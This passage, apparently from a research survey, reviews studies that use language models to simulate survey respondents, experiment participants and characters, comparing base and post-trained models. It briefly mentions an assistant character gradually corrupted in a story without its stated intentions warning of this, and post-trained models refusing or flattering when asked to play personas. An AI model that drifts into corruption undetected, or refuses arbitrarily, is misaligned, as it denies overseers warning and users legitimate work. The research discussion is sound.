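The speaker in the formula is whoever produces the text, who may not be the character the researcher is interested in. Marks and colleagues had the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue this story well, a model has to track what Linda knows and what David wants. It also has to model what Marks and colleagues call the story's implicit author, who, unlike Linda, knows David's secret. Literary critics use the similar term "implied author" for the writer readers infer from a text, who may differ from the actual writer.

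The character and the author are the same person in an honest diary, but in a novel z belongs to the author. The characters' beliefs are only part of what the author has in mind, which is why the story about Pat could contain both Pat's wrong prediction and the narrator's correct physics.

An author can have plans for a character that the character doesn't share. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that writes its assistant into a story like *Breaking Bad*, in which a helpful character is gradually corrupted. The assistant wouldn't intend to become corrupt, so asking it about its intentions early in the story would give no warning.

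The implied author can also distort a survey. A prompt that describes a farmer might introduce the words of a real farmer or those of a satirist making fun of one. Suppose that half of real farmers support some policy, but 90 per cent of the farmers satirists invent do. A model that assigns equal probability to the two kinds of author will predict 70 per cent support. That prediction could match its training text perfectly and still overstate real farmers' support. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, similarly distinguishes answering as a member of a group would from imitating outsiders' stereotypes of the group. Writing the prompt in the first person, with the ordinary details people include when they talk about themselves, should make a real farmer more probable, but it can't rule out a satirist, who may also write in the first person.

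## Simulated participants as a sample of a population

A single simulated participant is weak evidence, since a model can write a farmer with almost any opinion. With a thousand of them, a researcher can check whether they disagree on the same questions as real people do, and along the same lines of age, religion and party. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, call this similarity algorithmic fidelity and define it as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model match those in a range of human groups.

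### Voters made from survey records

Argyle and colleagues used the largest version of GPT-3, a base model. People who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters, so the model's unprompted guess about an election would reflect the wrong mix of people. Their remedy, which they call silicon sampling, takes the mix from a survey. If V is a vote and B is a voter's background, then

$$P(V)=\sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P(B)$$

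The model supplies P(V | B), the probability of a vote given a voter's background, and a representative survey supplies P(B), the share of voters with that background. Suppose a model gives rural people a 0.7 probability of voting Republican and city people 0.3, and city people wrote 80 per cent of its training text and rural people the rest. Without a background in the prompt, the model would put the probability of a Republican vote at about 0.38. If a survey finds that half of voters are rural, the corrected estimate is 0.5. The method doesn't correct errors in the model's estimate of how rural people vote.

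Argyle and colleagues wrote a short first-person background for each respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Each background gave up to ten facts, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party, in sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican". It ended with "In 2016, I voted for", with the year changed for other elections, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each candidate's name. To compare individuals, they counted a probability above one half for the Republican candidate as a Republican vote.

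| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Agreement, everyone | Agreement, strong partisans | Agreement, independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 97% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 97% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 97% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it doesn't include how anyone voted in 2020. But the backgrounds included the respondent's party, and a strong Republican's vote is easy to guess. GPT-3 did little better than chance in 2020 on independents, whose party gives no clue to their vote. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also expect independents to be hard to predict. That is fair, but most of GPT-3's agreement with the respondents still comes from the voters who are easiest to predict.

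"Out of One, Many" proposes four criteria for fidelity. The model's text should pass for human writing, allow readers to infer the speaker's background, and follow naturally from that background. The relationships between the model's answers should also match those in human data. The paper sets no numerical thresholds and instead calls for repeated evidence across surveys and groups.

To test the first two criteria, the researchers had GPT-3 list four words describing each party, as people had done in an earlier survey, and hired 2,873 people to judge the lists. The judges thought a human had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1 per cent of the human lists and 52.8 per cent of GPT-3's. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

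For the last criterion, the researchers gave GPT-3 eleven of a respondent's answers and had it predict a twelfth. They then measured how strongly pairs of answers were associated, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's values averaged 0.026 below the human ones, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this average.

Later results have varied much more. *Answering the persona, not the person*, a 2026 paper on synthetic respondents, cites a review of 25 studies with mixed findings and a simulation of the European Social Survey. In that simulation, the correlation between simulated and real country averages was typically −0.03, but rose to 0.52 when the prompt named the country. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports simulated results within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but off by up to 12.8 points on newer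 or less prominent questions. Its publisher, Verasight, is a survey company with an interest in the answer. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a model's training text covers presidential politics far more than most things pollsters ask about, which also made elections a favourable first test for GPT-3.

### Experiments on Mr Wagner and Ms Huang

People don't always do what they tell a pollster they would do, so Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) simulated behavioural experiments in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. In their "Turing Experiments", a program writes the record of a study, a model fills in what each participant does, and the researcher compares the totals with those from people. The simulated participants had only a title and a surname, such as Ms. Huang or Mr. Wagner. Combining two titles with 100 surnames from each of five racial groups in the United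 States census produced 1,000 participants. The models were post-trained versions of OpenAI's GPT, although the prompts were the kind of unfinished documents that suit a base model.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People often reject offers they find unfair, although someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. The most capable of the five models tested on this game showed the same pattern, almost always accepting half or more and rarely accepting a dollar or less. The smaller models' decisions hardly depended on the offer. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60 per cent of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20 per cent of the time. Human studies don't consistently find a gender difference here, so the titles in the participants'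 names may have brought out a stereotype.

Garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, mislead the reader about their grammar. Aher and colleagues asked each simulated participant whether 24 such sentences were grammatical, along with versions in which a comma removed the ambiguity. The model that had done best on the ultimatum game judged each garden-path sentence ungrammatical more often than the version with the comma, which is consistent with the difficulty people have.

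They also simulated Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which the participants didn't know were fake. The model generated a description of what each participant did at each of 30 shock levels, and a separate prompt classified the action as a shock or a refusal. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 obeyed to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 (65 per cent). With only 40 people in the original study, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The greater worry is that the model's training data almost certainly included accounts of Milgram's study. Aher and colleagues therefore wrote a new scenario with the same structure, and new garden-path sentences, so that the model couldn't simply repeat its training data.

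The last experiment failed to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, in which the median of many people's guesses is often better than most individual guesses because their errors tend to cancel. Aher and colleagues asked ten general-knowledge questions, including the melting point of aluminium. With one of the newer post-trained models, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to every question, so the median was correct without any errors having to cancel. Earlier models showed less of this "hyper-accuracy distortion", and Aher and colleagues suspect that training for truthfulness caused it. They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old wondering how long it would take to drive to the moon, and in the story the child divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour to get 3,982 hours.

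### Life stories written by a base model

A surname specifies even less about a person than a list of traits does. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) instead give the model a life story, a method they call Anthology. Real life stories are expensive to collect and hard to share without exposing the people in them, so the researchers had base models write roughly 10,000 of them.

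The method begins with the prompt "Tell me about yourself", worded plainly because academic wording tends to produce educated speakers. The model continues the text at temperature 1. In one story, the narrator, now past 60, grew up poor in the backwoods and sometimes had Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk for breakfast. The narrator's mother spent the child's allowance on roses, and the child would have preferred bread but didn't dare to say so. The model supplied the narrator's age, poverty and mixed feelings about a parent without being asked for them.

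The researchers then need to know each narrator's demographics, but a story may never mention income or political party. They therefore ask the model each demographic question several times after the story and record how often it gives each answer. This gives each narrator a set of probabilities for each question instead of a single profile.

Next they match the stories to the people who took a real survey. The score for a person with traits t₁ to tₖ and a given story is the product of the probabilities that the story's narrator has each trait:

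$$w=\prod_{l=1}^{k}P(d_l=t_l)$$

If a narrator answers "over 65" in 90 per cent of draws, "woman" in 80 per cent and "Democrat" in 50 per cent, the story's score for a 70-year-old woman who is a Democrat is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. In greedy matching, each person gets the story with the highest score for them, even if someone else already has it. The alternative uses each story at most once and maximises the total score. Its results were usually slightly further from the human answers, probably because some people get a poor match.

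Finally, the researchers add the real person's demographics to the story and ask the survey questions in order, keeping earlier answers in the context. The questions come from three Pew Research Center surveys. Pew has also tried simulated respondents but doesn't report results from them. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between simulated and human answers, so lower is better. Both models are base models, and the life-story results use greedy matching.

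| Model and prompt | Food and medicine, 2016 | Politics, 2021 | AI and human enhancement, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, short biography of traits | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B, traits as questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3 70B, life stories | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, short biography of traits | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, traits as questions and answers | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
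| Mixtral 8x22B, life stories | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| One random half of the humans against the other | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama 3, samples built from life stories were between 3 and 10 per cent closer to the human sample than those built from the better of the two trait prompts. With Mixtral, the short biography gave a closer match than life stories on two of the three surveys. With both models, the distance between the life-story samples and the human sample was more than three times the distance between two halves of the human sample. The match was also worse for older people, with a distance of 0.303 for those over 65 and 0.200 for those under 50 on the 2016 survey.

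Moon and colleagues report improvements of up to 18 per cent in matching the answers and 27 per cent in matching the correlations between them. These figures correspond to their comparison of greedy matching with random matching, so they measure how much it helps to choose the right story, not how much it helps to have one. Llama 3 with randomly chosen stories was at a distance of 0.270, worse than with no story. Evidently, a line of demographics after the story doesn't cancel the story's effect on the model's answers.

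### Longer interviews and partisan feeling

To create longer stories, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, interviewed base models with open questions from the American Voices Project, a Stanford study of ordinary Americans' lives. Base models tend to lose consistency or go off topic when they write at length. A narrator born and raised in California might later claim to have always lived in another state, and some answers turned into web code or unrelated text, such as a credit for hurdy-gurdy sounds. A post-trained model therefore checked each answer and rejected those with contradictions, stray code or swapped roles, but did not reject answers for the opinions they expressed. This produced about 40,000 interviews, averaging 2,500 tokens each.

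The simulated participants were tested on what Democrats and Republicans think of each other. These questions are well suited to separating a real member's view from an outsider's stereotype, because partisans are known to misjudge the other side. One measure was the gap between the two parties' average ratings of Democrats, and the same gap for ratings of Republicans. Among human participants, both gaps were about 1.6. When the base model Mistral Small was given a participant's traits as questions and answers, the gaps were only 0.05 and 0.12, so its Democrats and Republicans hardly differed. Long interviews raised the gaps to 1.02 and 1.07, little more than the 1.00 and 1.01 reached with Anthology's short stories. With Mixtral, replacing the short stories with long interviews roughly doubled the gaps, from 0.71 and 0.60 to 1.26 and 1.32.

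Partisans also overestimate how harshly the other side judges them. With the list of traits, Llama 3.1 got the direction of this error wrong, giving −1.4 for Democrats and −0.8 for Republicans. With long interviews, it gave 0.2 for Democrats and 1.0 for Republicans, compared with a human figure of 1.2 for Republicans.

An interview's consistency seems to matter at least as much as its length. Removing incoherent interviews brought Mistral Small's answers on these questions 41 per cent closer to those of human Democrats and 54 per cent closer to those of human Republicans. This fits the hypothesis that a contradiction lowers the probability the model assigns to a single person speaking.

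In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about money rather than opinions. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the amount is tripled, and the receiver decides how much to return. Americans give more to members of their own party in both games. The researchers used base models with long interviews. They also told each simulated participant the year of the original study, and used prompts and checks to keep the participant's identity consistent.

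In a 2014 dictator game simulated with Mistral Small, average favouritism was $0.33 with neither addition and $0.72 with both, compared with $0.67 among people. For a 2019 study, using both additions raised the figure from $1.14 to $2.38, compared with $2.40 among people. The additions worked best together, and giving the year alone made the 2014 result worse. The simulation reproduced the favouritism more accurately than the amounts given, which were too high for everyone. In the 2014 game, simulated Republicans gave $3.95 to fellow Republicans and $3.38 to Democrats, while real ones gave $3.21 and $2.56.

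The political scientists who ran the 2019 study had suggested that their larger gap reflected growing hostility between the parties. Moon, Kang and colleagues simulated every combination of the two studies' years, instructions and groups of participants. Changing the instructions widened the gap by $1.18 on average and changing the year by $0.40, while changing the participants made almost no difference. The 2019 instructions ended with a reminder, in bold type, of the other player's party. Comparing the combinations is a good use of simulation because it turns a vague doubt about two studies into a specific hypothesis that an experiment on people could test. The hypothesis is still unconfirmed, since human results exist for only two of the eight combinations.

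### Interviews with real people

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults so that each simulation's answers could be checked against the real person's, which is impossible with an invented narrator. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, using the American Voices Project's questions. The participants then answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments, and they repeated everything but the interview two weeks later. In a 2026 revision of the study, the simulations use Claude Opus 5.5, a post-trained model, with instructions to answer as the person described in the prompt. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

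The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes and circumstances. For the simulations based on survey answers, the researchers removed the test questions from the prompt.

| Source of the predicted answer | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, every time | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from a paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
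| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given people's demographics, a much newer model than GPT-3 did barely better than guessing the most popular answer for everyone. Its simulation of a person matched a simulation with no information about anyone more often (75 per cent) than it matched the real person (61 per cent). With interviews and surveys together, it matched the no-information simulation 64 per cent of the time and the real person 73 per cent.

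The study is best known for a figure from its first version. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports it as agents matching people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own when asked again. Agents score about 87 per cent on this measure in the revised figures when built from interviews alone, and about 92 per cent when built from the combination. But always giving the most common answer would score 75 per cent, so most of the 85 per cent required no knowledge of the individual.

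The interviews seem to help mainly because of the facts in them. When a model reduced each one to bullet points, removing the person's way of speaking, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. With only a random fifth of the transcript, accuracy was still 67.1 per cent. People stated the answer outright in their interviews for about one question in ten, and gave grounds for inferring it for another four in ten. Voice added very little for an assistant answering the General Social Survey, although part of the case for Anthology is that a story's voice conveys values that its facts don't. A base model might make more use of voice.

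Richer information also made the sample as a whole more realistic. Answers simulated from demographics had 70 per cent of the spread of human answers, and those simulated from interviews and surveys had 87 per cent. In the five experiments, simulations from demographics exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the richer ones by 4.9. A researcher who used either set of effects to choose a sample size would recruit far too few people.

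Interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated players' choices were too close to the ones that earned the most money, much as the simulated participants in Aher and colleagues' study knew too much about aluminium. This result is compatible with the success with partisan games, because Moon, Kang and colleagues compared average differences between groups, while Park and colleagues tried to predict what each person would do. A simulation can get a party's favouritism right and still assign the generous choices to the wrong people. The two studies also used different kinds of model, so we can't tell from them whether a base model would have predicted the individuals better.

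Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A researcher may not need a language model to predict answers to questions that other participants have already answered. A conventional statistical method, trained on those answers and given each person's demographics and other survey responses, was right 72.6 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as Claude Opus 5.5 with all the information it was given. Unlike the statistical method, a language model can attempt a question that nobody has answered yet.

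## Base models and assistants compared as participants

The studies described so far can't show how much post-training matters, because they also differ in their prompts, questions and participants. A fairer comparison would be to give the same task to a base model and the assistant its developers made from it. Kang and colleagues make this comparison using conversations. They argue that many failures blamed on language models in general come from asking an assistant to play a person.

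*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* names five obstacles to simulating people: diversity, bias, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), alienness (reaching human-looking answers by inhuman means) and generalisation to new situations. Kang and colleagues attribute the first four to post-training and say base models don't share them. In his dissertation, Kang argues that an assistant told to behave as a user interprets how users ought to behave, whereas a base model continues the text as users actually do.

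This claim is too strong for at least two of the four. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models inherit the biases of text on the web. Habryka's objection to the simulator view, that a network may predict people without working as they do, applies to base models as much as to assistants.

### Predicting the next turn in a conversation

Kang and colleagues used five collections of conversations: Reddit threads, two sets of people's chats with AI assistants (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), enquiries to a booking service (MultiWOZ), and pairs of people planning a trip (DialOp). They cut each conversation off before a human turn and had every model write that turn eight times. The base models received the transcript, ending with the speaker's label, and the post-trained models also received an instruction to continue as the user. They chose seven pairs of models, the largest with 24 billion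 parameters, and give full results for six.

Their first measure is perplexity, which shows how surprising a model finds a text. If a model gives the T tokens of a reply the probabilities p₁ to p_T, the reply's perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model that matched human conversation perfectly would have about the same perplexity on human replies as on its own.

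The second measure, MAUVE, compares whole collections of replies. It groups replies with similar content and checks whether human and model replies fall into the groups in the same proportions. A score of 1 means the two collections are indistinguishable. The score falls if the model leaves out kinds of reply that people give or adds kinds that they don't. The third measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many of the eight replies to a conversation are distinct, so eight copies of one reply would score 1.

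The results for Reddit show the pattern in the three largest pairs.

| Model | Perplexity of human replies | Perplexity of its own replies | MAUVE | Different replies out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
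| Qwen3 14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 3.3 |

In all six pairs and all five collections, the base model assigned higher probability to the human replies than the post-trained model did, and it produced more varied replies. It also had the higher MAUVE score in 28 of the 30 comparisons. The two exceptions were Qwen2.5 models on the booking enquiries, where callers mostly want the same few things.

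The size of the gap is less certain. The post-trained Qwen3 is a reasoning model that normally writes out its reasoning before it replies, so it may assign human replies a low probability partly because they lack that reasoning. The variety scores also have no human benchmark, because each conversation has only one real reply. On Reddit, the base models assigned their own replies lower probability than the human ones, which suggests they write more erratically than people. In one WildChat conversation, a person asks the assistant whether it is ChatGPT 4, gets an evasive answer, and then asks which version it is. Mistral's base model wrote "How can we make you the me?" at this point. Its post-trained version wrote the more sensible but blander "What can you do?"

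Kang and colleagues also labelled each turn in the booking enquiries by what it does, such as giving information, making a request or saying thank you. They measured how far the frequencies of these acts were from the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. For sequences of three turns, Mistral's base model scored 0.330 and its post-trained version 0.346. Qwen3 14B showed a larger difference, 0.331 against 0.389, but the post-trained Qwen2.5 14B was slightly closer to people than its base model, so post-training did not consistently make the models less humanlike on this measure.

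A clearer difference appeared in the trip planning, where each user has a private list of wishes. One planner opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The human user and the base model both said they were fine and thanked the planner. The post-trained model answered that it was in town for the day and wanted places with outdoor seating that were safe from COVID. Post-trained models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per turn, base models between 0.9 and 1.2, and people 0.9. Some of this gap comes from the counting, since post-trained models tended to copy the wording of the list, which makes their wishes easier to spot. But the example shows a problem for anyone simulating an interview. An assistant treats the description of a person as instructions to carry out, so it recites the profile in reply to a greeting, which a real person doesn't do.

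### Where people agree and where they differ

SimBench, the collection of twenty datasets introduced earlier, gives a less one-sided result. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, measured by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly spread. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew (correlation −0.94) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which for two options is a split of about 76 to 24. Above that, the base models did better.

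One mechanism can produce both effects. While next-token training preserves minority answers, preference training favours the answers that raters like. In the usual form of this training, a second term keeps the model close to the original, and the ideal result is

$$\sigma(x)\propto p(x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where p(x) is the original probability of answer x, r(x) is its reward, and β sets how strongly the model is held to the original. Suppose a base model gives answers A and B probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent on two different questions, and the reward for A is high enough to multiply the odds in its favour by seven. The probability of A rises to 91 per cent on both. If 95 per cent of people choose A on the first question, the total variation distance falls from 0.35 to 0.04. If 60 per cent choose A on the second, it rises from 0 to 0.31. The same sharpening has repaired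 one simulation and ruined the other.

The training material also favours one style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) points out that developers select helpful, polished and structured examples, a much narrower range of writing than the web. This would make the participants an assistant simulates sound alike even when they disagree.

Hu and colleagues tried to separate the harms of post-training from its benefits. In their statistical analysis, the loss of spread lowered scores by 1.74 points, while everything else that post-training changed raised them by 6.46, probably because the models followed the task better. Above about 10 billion parameters, post-trained models scored higher overall. Qwen2.5 72B rose from 13.3 to 27.6 out of 100, and the best of the 45 models tested, the assistant Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 40.8. Post-training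 often made small models worse, and the post-trained OLMo 2 7B scored −21.4, far below blind guessing.

These totals are evidence against a simple preference for base models, but they aren't directly comparable, because the assistants were forecasting a population's answers while the base models were answering as members of it. The scores of eight models also correlated strongly (0.94) with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, as one would expect if knowing about people helps with the task. Asking models to reason at length before answering made little difference.

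Even as forecasters, the best assistants predicted some kinds of people poorly. They often did worse than blind guessing on surveys of Machiavellianism and belief in conspiracies, possibly because post-training discourages both. Training a model to favor the answer that raters prefer doesn't help it predict a population that prefers a different one. On questions chosen because social groups differ on them, the five best models lost an average of 9.9 points when asked about people with a particular level of religious practice, but only 1.2 when asked about men or women.

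### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, gave both kinds of model the same test. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, for example, participants press one key for a real word, such as "seaplane", and another for an invented one, such as "bunkpunk". The researchers measured the probability that a model gave to each response, given the instructions and everything the person had already done, rather than asking the assistants to forecast percentages.

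Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version did in almost every comparison. The differences were small. Binz and colleagues report them as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Training to follow instructions made predictions worse by 0.11, training to reason by 0.14, and training to process images by 0.07. They scored every model without the chat format. Using it made the assistants' predictions even worse, especially Qwen3's.

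The gap has grown with newer models, while the base models have got better at predicting people. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap was 0.02 in Qwen 2, 0.04 in Qwen 2.5, 0.13 in Qwen 3 and 0.16 in Qwen 3.5. A more capable assistant will therefore not necessarily be a better participant.

Sharpening alone can't explain these results. If post-training only exaggerated a base model's preferences, the most likely response would stay the same, and so would the share of responses that the model predicted correctly. That share also fell, so post-training must have changed which response was most likely. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases that a base model picks up from human writing. Aher and colleagues' simulated participants, who all knew the melting point of aluminium,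 fit this explanation.

Descriptions of the participants hardly helped either kind of model. Binz and colleagues put interview-style facts before the transcript, including age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, and it stayed small in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. But by the middle of a session the model has seen dozens of the person's choices, which may leave little for their age to add. The result doesn't rule out a benefit when the description is all the model has. The descriptions were also lists of facts, not life stories like those in Anthology.

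### What base models do badly

In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models and concluded that neither kind is always better for simulating people. Two of the researchers, Argyle and Busby, helped to invent silicon sampling, using a base model. The paper's first study tests whether a model takes on a persona and gives an opinion that fits it, without refusing or moralising. The researchers recommend running a simple test of this kind before choosing a model.

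A post-trained model is easier to steer into a role than a base model because it follows instructions, but it may refuse to answer in that role. Lyman and colleagues describe earlier work in which GPT-4's refusals depended on details as trivial as which sports team someone supported. If refusals are more common for some groups than others, the remaining answers are a biased sample. Post-trained models also vary less when a researcher repeats the same prompt, yet small changes in wording can turn an answer into a refusal. Survey results could therefore look precise but still depend on how the questions were worded.

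A base model is harder to question than an assistant, because the researcher has to write a document that makes an answer the likely continuation. The reply may go off topic, as some simulated life interviews did when they turned into web code. Over a long conversation, a base model may lose track of what the speaker wanted. Kang and colleagues trace some of this to the training text, in which most conversations are short and few follow a person for months or years. Base models can also write abusive text, which is useful in a study of online abuse but a hazard if real participants will read it.

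Both base models and assistants have knowledge that the people they simulate would lack. A simulated twelve-year-old, for example, can draw on what the model learned from Wikipedia, and neither a life story nor an instruction reliably removes that knowledge. According to Kang and colleagues, base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but less often than people make them. This matters most for simulated pupils, because teachers need to see the mistakes pupils make.

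Text is also better evidence of what people say than of what they do. Kang and colleagues therefore suggest asking a simulated participant what they just did instead of what they will do. People usually report past actions straightforwardly, while their stated intentions include hopes they often don't fulfill. The suggestion is plausible, but they don't test it, and people also misremember and flatter themselves when they describe the past.

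### An assistant that only selects

Kang and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of model in a "tandem model". A base model writes several candidate replies, and a post-trained model chooses one. The post-trained model must copy its choice exactly, so it can reject a reply that makes no sense but can't rewrite one in its own style. In one version, the post-trained model first writes down what the speaker believes, wants and intends to do, then scores the candidates against this plan. In another, it goes through the candidates in order and takes the first that meets every item on a checklist.

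The table compares Mistral's base model alone with a tandem in which the post-trained Qwen3 14B selects from its replies.

| Conversations | MAUVE, base alone | MAUVE, tandem | Different replies, base alone | Different replies, tandem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| WildChat | 0.97 | 0.97 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95 | 0.94 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Booking enquiries | 0.67 | 0.87 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
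| Trip planning | 0.59 | 0.57 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

Kang and colleagues' figures support a more modest conclusion than their claim that tandem models have the best overall accuracy and diversity. Selection reduced variety in every collection, and it brought the replies clearly closer to human ones only in the booking enquiries. In those enquiries, the tandem also had the most human pattern of requests and other acts, scoring 0.280 for three turns compared with 0.330 for the base model alone (lower is closer to human). This gain depended on the base model. When Qwen3's base model wrote the candidates instead, the MAUVE score for booking enquiries fell from 0.71 to 0.40.

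The tandem results show that the model writing the replies matters more than the model selecting them. When the post-trained Qwen3 selected from its own replies to Reddit threads, MAUVE was 0.73 and only 3.1 of the eight replies were different. Selection can't restore kinds of reply that the writing model never produces. It is therefore most useful when a base model's main fault is an occasional absurd reply, and least useful when the selector would remove odd but human replies.

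The same arrangement might help with excess knowledge. A selector could estimate how likely someone with the participant's background is to know a fact, and accept replies that use the fact at that rate. If 30 per cent of twelve-year-olds know a fact, the selector would accept the correct answer 30 per cent of the time and otherwise have the base model generate another reply without it. Kang and colleagues are still exploring this idea, which would work only if an assistant could judge how much twelve-year-olds know.

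### Training on human choices

Post-training can produce models other than assistants. Centaur, which Binz and other researchers introduced in 2025, is a Llama model trained further on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains the choices of about 60,000 people in psychology experiments. Like next-token training, this further training rewards the model for predicting what a participant chose, whether or not the choice was sensible.

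Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments that weren't part of its training. Its predictions of people's responses improved by an average of 0.28 in Cohen's d (standard error 0.10). This gain is more than twice the average loss from training models to follow instructions, so further training doesn't necessarily make predictions worse.

Centaur did less well outside the laboratory. It scored 8.5 on SimBench, which consists mostly of surveys and judgements. That was better than the 70-billion-parameter base model it came from, but well below the 16.6 scored by the ordinary post-trained version of that model. The ordinary version gained on questions where people agree, while Centaur kept the base model's ability to represent disagreement. Centaur also failed a later test in which researchers reworded its tasks, which raises doubts about how far its success in psychology experiments would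 carry over to new ones.

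## Experiments with fictional characters and named people

Researchers who simulate a particular person or fictional character have to decide what counts as a right answer. They can check simulated nurses against a survey of real nurses, but they can't survey Beethoven. Studies have used very different standards, so a high score in one may be weak evidence of how a model would do in another.

In these experiments, the researcher chooses a figure, gets a model to write as that figure, gives it a questionnaire, game or interview, and scores the result. The simplest method is to name the figure in the prompt, which can also include a biography, sample dialogue or the person's own writings. Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which changes the network itself through further training on a smaller body of text.

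The effect of a name in a prompt depends on what the model learned about that person or character. *Speak, Memory* (2023) tested GPT-4, a post-trained model, by having it fill in names removed from passages of novels. Of the 20 copyrighted books on which it was most accurate, 12 were science fiction or fantasy, including *Harry Potter*, but it scored poorly on prizewinning books by Black authors. The name Hermione Granger may therefore produce a more detailed character than the name of an equally complex character from a less famous novel. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) tests models with the characters' names hidden, which helps to separate what a model has already learned about a character from how well it can use a description.

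The choice of standard for judging a model's portrayal matters because the same answer can do well by one standard and badly by another. If a model plays Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, a researcher could compare its answers with his letters, have a historian judge them, or ask the public whether they sound like him. If it plays a character in a novel, the researcher could compare its answers with what the character does in the book.

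### A philosopher who could answer for himself

A model's imitation of a living person can be compared with that person's own answers. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without picking the best ones. For each question, people then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

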